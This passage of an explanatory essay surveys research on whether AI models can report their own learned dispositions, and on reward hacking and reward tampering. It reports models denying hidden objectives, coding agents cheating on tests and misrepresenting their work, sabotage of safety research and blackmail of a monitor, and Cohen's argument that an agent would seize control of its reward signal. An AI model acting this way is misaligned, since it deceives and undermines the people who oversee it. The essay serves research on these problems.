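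Agarwal tried to fix the reward by giving the model credit for avoiding the banned ingredients when asked what it would use itself, and for including them when asked about a chef. Throughout training, whenever one reward rose, the other fell, and the model ended up using the banned ingredients almost everywhere.

The model might still have had access to some of the rule. When asked which ingredients it would personally use, it correctly predicted whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal signals, was correct 83.8% of the time. But garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes behind these figures. A model that leaves all five ingredients out of about 90% of dishes could not have written those recipes, so the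 figures probably don't describe either of the models that had learned the rule.

The experiment shows that a model can follow a rewarded rule almost perfectly and still be worse at stating it than it was before training. It covers only one small model and one kind of rule, so it cannot show that reinforcement generally leaves models less able to describe themselves.

### Observing a disposition or guessing it

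People's explanations of their own behaviour raise the same problem. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and, when asked for a reason, give a cause that seems plausible. In one study, shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. Unlike Hefferline's participants, who did not notice their own twitches, the shoppers knew what they had done but were wrong about why.

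A plausible guess about the causes of one's own behavior is often right, and then it looks just like self-observation. Nisbett and Wilson therefore compared people's explanations of their behavior with those of outsiders who could only guess. In several cases the outsiders gave much the same answers, so people could have produced their explanations without observing their own thinking.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied this kind of control to language models in nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as sycophancy, reward hacking and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, in each of many academic subjects, and then asked the model to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would mean that the predictions tracked the model's behaviour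 perfectly from subject to subject, and 0 that they did not track it at all.

| Who the question was about, and what the model saw | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Itself, with a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| AI agents in general, with the same description | 0.16 |
| Itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
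| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The result for agents in general may be partly due to averaging, which cancels out noise in individual answers, but other results support the same conclusion. Each model's predictions about itself matched other models almost as well as they matched the model that made them (0.25 compared with 0.27). When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, whereas a separate model that read the same records reached 0.28.

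When the question named them, models consistently estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn what AI assistants are generally like from text about them, and that nothing in their training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies.

On some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was little to know about each one in particular. But direct self-reports also failed where models differed widely, for instance in how they followed company policies as customer-service agents. The larger, more recent models were not detectably better, though the estimate was too imprecise to exclude a small improvement. Predictions based on the exact questions added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, mainly for sycophancy and demographic bias,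 which is a small sign of something more than general knowledge.

These results conflict less with the gambling model than they seem to. That model had one strong tendency, which a single answer could express. Blandfort and Pawar asked how ordinary tendencies vary across many situations. They suggest that the processing that produces an answer represents properties of that answer, but that no single run of the model represents a rate across situations.

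The researchers also tried to teach four models self-knowledge by fine-tuning each on records of its own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### A model trained to deny its objective

A model may be able to report what it has learned and still deny it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit invented biases in reward models and to conceal this. One such bias was that reward models favour answers that mention a country's population in brackets, even when it's irrelevant. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and according to *AuditBench* (2026), three detected it.

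The model's trainers gave it texts that described the biases and examples of how to exploit them, whereas the boat and the CoinRun agent learned from reward alone. If the model says that its reward model gives higher scores to answers with population figures, it may be repeating what it read, so its answers can't show whether reward alone produces self-knowledge.

Anthropic later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it for other researchers to study. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked this version 100 general questions about its behaviour, and it admitted to 2 of its 52 biases. This result is weak evidence about what the model knew, because its training had made it less likely to admit to its biases.

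In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote the hidden objective into the prompt, so that ignorance could not explain a model's failure to report it. For example, they told GPT-4.1 to book only American Airlines flights, though these were far more expensive, and to keep this secret. The model denied having a hidden objective whenever they asked.

They then fine-tuned it on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether the answer was correct. None of these exchanges involved a secret. Afterwards, the model nearly always admitted to having a hidden objective and almost never claimed one it didn't have. It described between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. So a model that denies having an objective may still be able to report it after a little training. But because the objective was in the prompt,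 the experiment doesn't show that a model can report a disposition stored only in its parameters.

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, came closer to testing that, using Anthropic's rebuilt model. They trained an adapter that stays off while the model answers, then switches on to review the answer as a second, honest persona. It flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a bias and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting a bias. An ordinary copy of Llama 3.3 70B, reading the same answers from outside, flagged 46.1% of those that exploited a bias.

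Dietz and colleagues take the 50-point gap as evidence that the persona draws on knowledge an outside reader lacks. It probably does, but that knowledge need not be about what caused the answer. The outside reader had not read the texts about the invented biases or been trained to review answers. Someone who knew the list of biases could look for population figures in brackets without access to the model's internal signals. A better control would be a second model, given the same texts and review training, judging answers it did not write.

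### Training models to report what they learned

Shenoy and colleagues trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained a single adapter that, when added to any of the copies, makes that copy describe its own behaviour.

They tested the adapter on 56 models from AuditBench, each with a hidden behaviour that it had been adversarially trained not to confess. The adapter produced a correct description of the behaviour from 50 of them at least some of the time. An automated investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internal signals directly.

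Adding the adapter to the rebuilt reward-model exploiter raised the number of its biases that the model admitted from 2 to 16. Even then, the model never stated the objective that connected them, which was to score highly with reward models.

These results are better evidence than the earlier experiments that the reports depend on what each model has learned. Every model was asked the same questions, so a guess about AI in general would have produced the same answer each time. For some behaviours, a model could still answer correctly without any self-knowledge, by showing the behaviour in its answer. One copy had learned to mention tidal pools in any context, so it might mention them when asked about its habits. That can't explain a correct report from a copy that makes errors only when asked to fix spelling, because a question about habits doesn't trigger the behaviour.

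Much of the information seems to be in the model before anyone adds an adapter. In a 14-billion-parameter model, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out an existing ability, though they don't claim the reports meet a strict definition of introspection.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When added to the original Llama model, it often described behaviours from the training set that the model did not have. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models trained to deliberately underperform on tests. These models reported some such behaviour in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not have the behaviour. An auditor would have to check each report against what the model does.

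All these behaviours were trained in deliberately, whereas OpenAI did not set out to teach ChatGPT about goblins. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied unintended changes. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published by others, many trained for purposes unrelated to safety. For each model, they measured whether fine-tuning had made it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, then trained adapters to report the change. The adapters also worked on models and categories of harm that were not in their training data.

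Yoshida and colleagues swapped internal signals between runs to see which swaps changed the verdict. The verdict depended mainly on the original model's weights in the late layers. The adapter may therefore rely partly on general expectations, although those weights also process signals that fine-tuning has already altered. A new kind of adapter, which receives the changes made by fine-tuning as a separate input, relied more on those changes and was generally more accurate.

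It is still unclear how well the method would work on habits learned from reward, because Shenoy and colleagues trained their adapter on models that had learned their dispositions by imitating examples.

### Motives in the chain of thought

Another source of evidence is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that some language models write before answering. It can look like a record of the model's motives. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen who studied random rewards) tested whether it is such a record by giving models hints to the answers. A researcher can show that a hint affected the answer by asking the same question with and without it, then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

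According to Dietz and colleagues' summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and outcome-based reinforcement did not raise the rate above 28%. The update rule gives no reason to expect a higher rate if the reward depends only on the final answer, because reasoning that mentions the hint then receives the same reward as reasoning that omits it, for the same answer.

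Recent coding agents have been much more open in their reasoning. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents tests that contradicted the written specification and examined 467 episodes in which five models cheated. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 34%, it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice.

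*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found less awareness in what agents wrote. In 59.3% of 681 runs with reward hacking, the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 42.7% of the runs, it identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy.

The results may differ from those of the hint experiments partly because the tasks differ. A model can use a hint without writing anything about it, but to cheat on a contradictory test it usually has to work out what result the test requires and write code to produce it. If so, reasoning text is better evidence about acts that take several steps than about influences that don't require any. A motive stated in the text is fairly good evidence that the model acted on it, but the lack of a stated motive is only weak evidence that the model had none.

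Even an accurate chain of thought describes only one episode. An agent that recognises each cheat as it happens could still misjudge how often it cheats, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it would underestimate.

The agents also disclosed less in their final reports than in their reasoning. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, 55% of the reports on cheating disclosed it at least partly, but only 30% explained the conflict clearly, and 22% misrepresented the code. In 34% of episodes, the agent knew about the conflict but did not disclose it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes and told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them.

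## Agents that work out how they are scored

Some of the coding agents that cheated on contradictory tests wondered in their reasoning whether a grader or reviewer would notice. The racing boat could not wonder this, because nothing in it represented a scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were strongly interested in how they were scored and devoted days of work to it. Such an agent knows something about what its reward measures, so it can look for ways to get reward that it has not already found by chance.

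### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent would come to pursue the signal that carries its reward, even if that signal had never been wrong. Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers have avoided the mistake OpenAI made with the boat.

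Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn how its actions affect its reward. In its experience, the reward has always equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded, so either number could be what determines the reward. Both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far, but they predict different rewards if somebody holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

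A capable agent that cares about its future reward has a reason to find out whether that reward depends on what the box displays or on what the camera sees. If it holds up a paper with a 1 on it to the camera, it will receive a reward of 1 whatever the box displays. That refutes the first hypothesis, and from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees.

The experiment can only come out one way, because it compares two predictions of the recorded reward, and the designers built the system to record the reward from the camera. It doesn't test which number the designers cared about. Everitt and colleagues' agent could not tell which of two places had a false reward, while Cohen and colleagues' agent can answer its question, but the answer takes it further from what the designers wanted. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself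 satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this.

Designers might try to teach the agent the difference by pressing a button to cancel the reward whenever something blocks the camera. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen points out that this would also fit a slightly longer hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He thinks enough corrections of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like somebody to find out.

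Whether the agent should bother with the experiment depends on what it stands to gain. Let p be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, g the extra reward per step from controlling the camera, N the number of steps it cares about, and c the cost of the experiment. The experiment is worth running if

p · g · N > c

Suppose the box shows 0.6, so that controlling the camera would add 0.4 per step, and running the experiment loses the agent 1 point of reward. If p is 1% and the agent cares about the next thousand steps, the expected gain is 4 points, so it should run the experiment. If it cares only about the next five steps, the expected gain is 0.02 points, so it shouldn't. If p is one in a billion, the agent shouldn't run it even if it cares about the next million steps.

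In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that tampering could lead to catastrophe. They describe an agent that never stops trying to make sure its camera will see a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. If the agent were powerful enough, it would take the energy that people need to survive.

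Cohen's interviewer objected that the agent could more easily change its own code to record a high reward. Cohen replied that this alone would not secure much reward, because people would notice and shut the agent down the next day.

### Six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues list six assumptions that the argument needs. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for a prize competition, Cohen gave odds that each assumption would fail for some share of very advanced agents whose developers were not trying to avoid the problem. He chose odds that were generous to optimists.

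| Assumption | Where it might fail | Cohen's odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including where reward comes from, at least as well as a person does | Narrow tasks, such as chess | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| The agent weighs the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts accordingly | Agents that avoid the unfamiliar or stay close to human behaviour | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
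| The agent has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis | Agents that have only ever known a simple artificial world | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| The experiment is possible and cheap | Agents that care only about the near future | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| The agent can probably gain control of its reward unless theory rules this out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
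| A far more capable agent would beat the people trying to stop it | No case that he finds likely | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

The third assumption can fail for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess, and reward comes from one of its memory cells". Cohen expects this protection to disappear as agents take on work that requires them to understand computers and cameras.

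He gave a 10% chance that every such agent would break at least one assumption. After adding the chances that laws, force or restraint would keep dangerous agents from being deployed, he put humanity's chance of survival at no more than 61%. These are one person's guesses, more useful for seeing where he thinks the argument is weakest than for estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

Designers could intervene at these weak points. An agent with a short horizon has less to gain from the experiment, but it can't carry out long-term plans, which are much of the reason for building it. An agent that imitates people has no reward to pursue, but it may never become much more capable than they are. Cohen and colleagues discuss both remedies, along with quantilising and two others, and have concerns about all five.

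### Whether an agent that predicts reward will pursue it

The first assumption has drawn the most criticism. Turner and others doubt that reinforcement usually produces agents that try to get reward. Cohen replied with an example in which an agent has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. An agent that only liked coins would do badly in a game without coins. To do well in every game, an agent has to spend its first few tries at each one finding out what brings reward, and then do that. Cohen argues that an agent that has found this strategy useful in games would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

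Cohen's critics answered that people do the same without being devoted to reward. Someone learning a game treats the score as a sign of what counts as success. One commenter on his essay described a monk who can predict that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but who refuses them because he can also predict that they would change his goals. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motive doesn't matter if it is trying to maximise its reward. In the same way, he said, we can predict what would happen to a wanted man who tried to enter the White House even if we don't know why he wanted to get in.

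That reply works for the video game, where anyone who plays seriously pursues the score, but it is less convincing outside the game, because the monk understands what would be rewarding as well as anyone and still turns it down.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learners that plan, describes how an agent could come to behave like the monk. His agents have a critic that learns to predict reward, like the one that helped to train the CoinRun agent. The agent judges a plan by the reward the critic predicts. The actual reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and then corrects the critic. If the agent has never tried anything like the plan, the critic's prediction depends on what it has learned about the things the plan involves, and can be wrong.

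Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 whenever somebody presses a button, and it has learned that a wire carries the signal. Tampering with the wire would give a reward of 10, but the critic has learned to value a working button, so it rates tampering at −1 and the agent leaves the wire alone. If the agent tampered once by accident, and the critic moved halfway towards the reward that followed, the rating would rise from −1 to 4.5. The critic would then rate tampering above pressing the button, and the agent would be inclined to tamper again. Byrnes compares this with addictive drugs, which many people avoid because they know what trying them could do.

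He doesn't find this reassuring. An agent that wants the button pressed has a reason to take control of the button, even if it never touches the wire. Correcting the critic afterwards also doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as copying itself to a computer its designers don't control.

One commenter argued that the agent's interest in the button would be hard to preserve. A very simple agent might be satisfied by videos of the button being pressed, a better one would want the real button pressed, and an even better one would follow the wire towards the reward. Byrnes replied that watching videos brings no reward, so an agent that keeps learning would lose interest in them. He also thinks that understanding the wire would not make the agent want to tamper with it, just as understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person an addict.

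Cohen and Byrnes therefore expect different behaviour from agents that know the same facts. Cohen's agent predicts how much reward each plan would bring, including plans it hasn't tried, and chooses the one that would bring the most. Byrnes's agent judges plans by values it has learned from past reward, and those values may favour the button over the reward signal. Which of them is right about a particular agent depends on how it evaluates plans, and we can't tell that just from knowing that it can predict its reward.

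Byrnes also distinguishes his agents from current language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from the human text they first learned to predict. Reinforcement then selects among tendencies the model already has.

### Which motives survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a way to compare these possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a Redwood Research post. They expect an AI to have patterns of thought, including motives, that make it behave in ways that lead training to select those patterns. Training can select a desire for reward, but it can also select a collection of habits or an unrelated long-term goal if that leads to the right behaviour during training.

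For example, suppose developers train a coding model on tasks where 5% of the tests are wrong, so it can pass them only by cheating. Suppose also that the model can pass every other test honestly. The table compares three motives the model might have.

| Motive | Tests passed in training | Tests passed if developers fix the errors | Behaviour when nobody is scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task as asked | 95% | 100% | Does the task |
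| Get the highest score | 100% | 100% | Hard to predict |
| Get through training, then pursue another goal | 100% | 100% | Pursues the other goal |

With the faulty tests, training favours the two motives that lead to cheating over the honest one, but doesn't favour either of those two over the other. Fixing the tests removes the advantage of cheating but doesn't favour honesty, because all three motives now earn the same reward. The developers are then in the same position as the CoinRun researchers before they moved any coins. Which motive the model ends up with depends on things other than the reward, such as how readily each one arises.

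*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motives. A model that wants a high score on its current task may keep behaving as it did in training, particularly if it thinks somebody might still be scoring it. A model with a hidden long-term goal has more reason to wait for a chance to pursue that goal. On this view, an interest in the score could be one of the less dangerous motives. This is compatible with Cohen's argument, because his agent wants to secure its reward far into the future.

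The model has two important gaps. It doesn't cover *reflection*, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and perhaps changes them. The follow-up post acknowledges this, and a commenter on the original post expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Another commenter points out that the line between training and deployment disappears if an AI keeps learning while people use it. Selection would then continue during use, so anyone predicting the AI's motives would have to specify which point in the process the prediction applies to.

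### Permission to cheat

If several motives can lead to the same rewarded act, changing how a model interprets the act might change what it learns from the reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025). They gave a language model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

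The model also began to misbehave in situations that had nothing to do with passing tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises how it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, faked agreement with its developers' aims and sabotaged safety research. In the sabotage test, MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to undermine the work in 12% of attempts. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

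MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the system prompt used in training to describe the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, worked more reliably than the other remedies they tried.

The result is surprising because the scoring was the same and the model cheated either way. But the update rule raises the probability of an act in a particular situation, which for a language model includes the prompt. Without permission, cheating is something a dishonest assistant would do, so training can make cheating more likely by making the model more like a dishonest assistant in general. With permission, an obedient assistant would cheat too, so training can make cheating more likely without making the model less obedient. This explanation fits the results, but they don't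 prove that this is what happens inside the model.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with a smaller, public set-up. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and gave it hints about how to cheat. They scored misalignment by combining ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague for misconduct or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompt permitted cheating, the models that learned to cheat scored about the same as those that never learned to.

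Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the harmless interpretation before reinforcement, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model seemed to accept this. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, kept to that view in debates, and was more approving of its own cheating.

But when this model learned to cheat through reinforcement without a permissive prompt, it became more misaligned than a model that had not seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had no effect, the chance of its runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126. The model was already somewhat more misaligned before reinforcement, mainly on the test with the monitoring system, but the result held when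 Jose and Stastny left that test out.

Training a model on documents can influence what it learns from later rewards. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that connected reward hacking with particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views after it learned to cheat. They think the other documents they tried failed because the model already associated cheating with misconduct, and that training on more text about reward hacking may have strengthened the association.

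This complicates the idea that understanding a reward changes its effect. If asked whether cheating was acceptable, the model would have seemed to hold the harmless interpretation, yet reinforcement affected it as if it did not. A prompt present during training may change what the model learns in a way that a belief it merely expresses does not.

The effect of permission is not fully settled either. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also tried to replicate the Anthropic study, found no measurable benefit from permission in the models they tested.

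Telling a model during training that bad behaviour is acceptable can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of bad behaviour with prompts that made it acceptable. The models behaved well on standard questions, but some misbehaved again when the system prompt resembled the one from training. Even harmless prompts or prompts with the opposite meaning could have this effect. The problem was smaller, but did not go away, when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, both of which make fine-tuning more like reinforcement.

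Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. Someone who tested only the standard questions would have concluded that the good examples had solved the problem.

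These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they can't show how often permission leaves hidden misbehaviour after reinforcement. But MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar when they followed reinforcement with a different remedy, ordinary safety training based on conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

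### Knowing the purpose and caring about it

An agent can be harder to correct if it understands how it is scored. If OpenAI had removed the targets from the lagoon, the boat would have had to find another loophole by accident. An agent that understands its scoring can search for one, as the drone in Hamilton's story would have had to. It may also notice when people are watching.

An agent that doesn't understand its reward has a different disadvantage, because nobody can explain a mistake to it. Developers could get the boat to race only by changing its score or its training. A language model can read a description of what its developers want, and the experiments with permission suggest that the description can sometimes change what the model learns as well as what it does.

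Knowing what people want doesn't give an agent a reason to help them. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that the man wants ice cream and that queueing is how to get it, but will join the queue only if the observer already wants ice cream, or perhaps wants to fit in. Hunters use what they know about an animal's wants to kill it. An agent could similarly use its knowledge of the designers' purpose to predict which kinds of cheating they would object to and when they would intervene.

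The same knowledge is useful in an agent already inclined to cooperate. In the coding tests described earlier, strict instructions stopped almost all of GPT-5's cheating on one set of puzzles but worked less well on o3.
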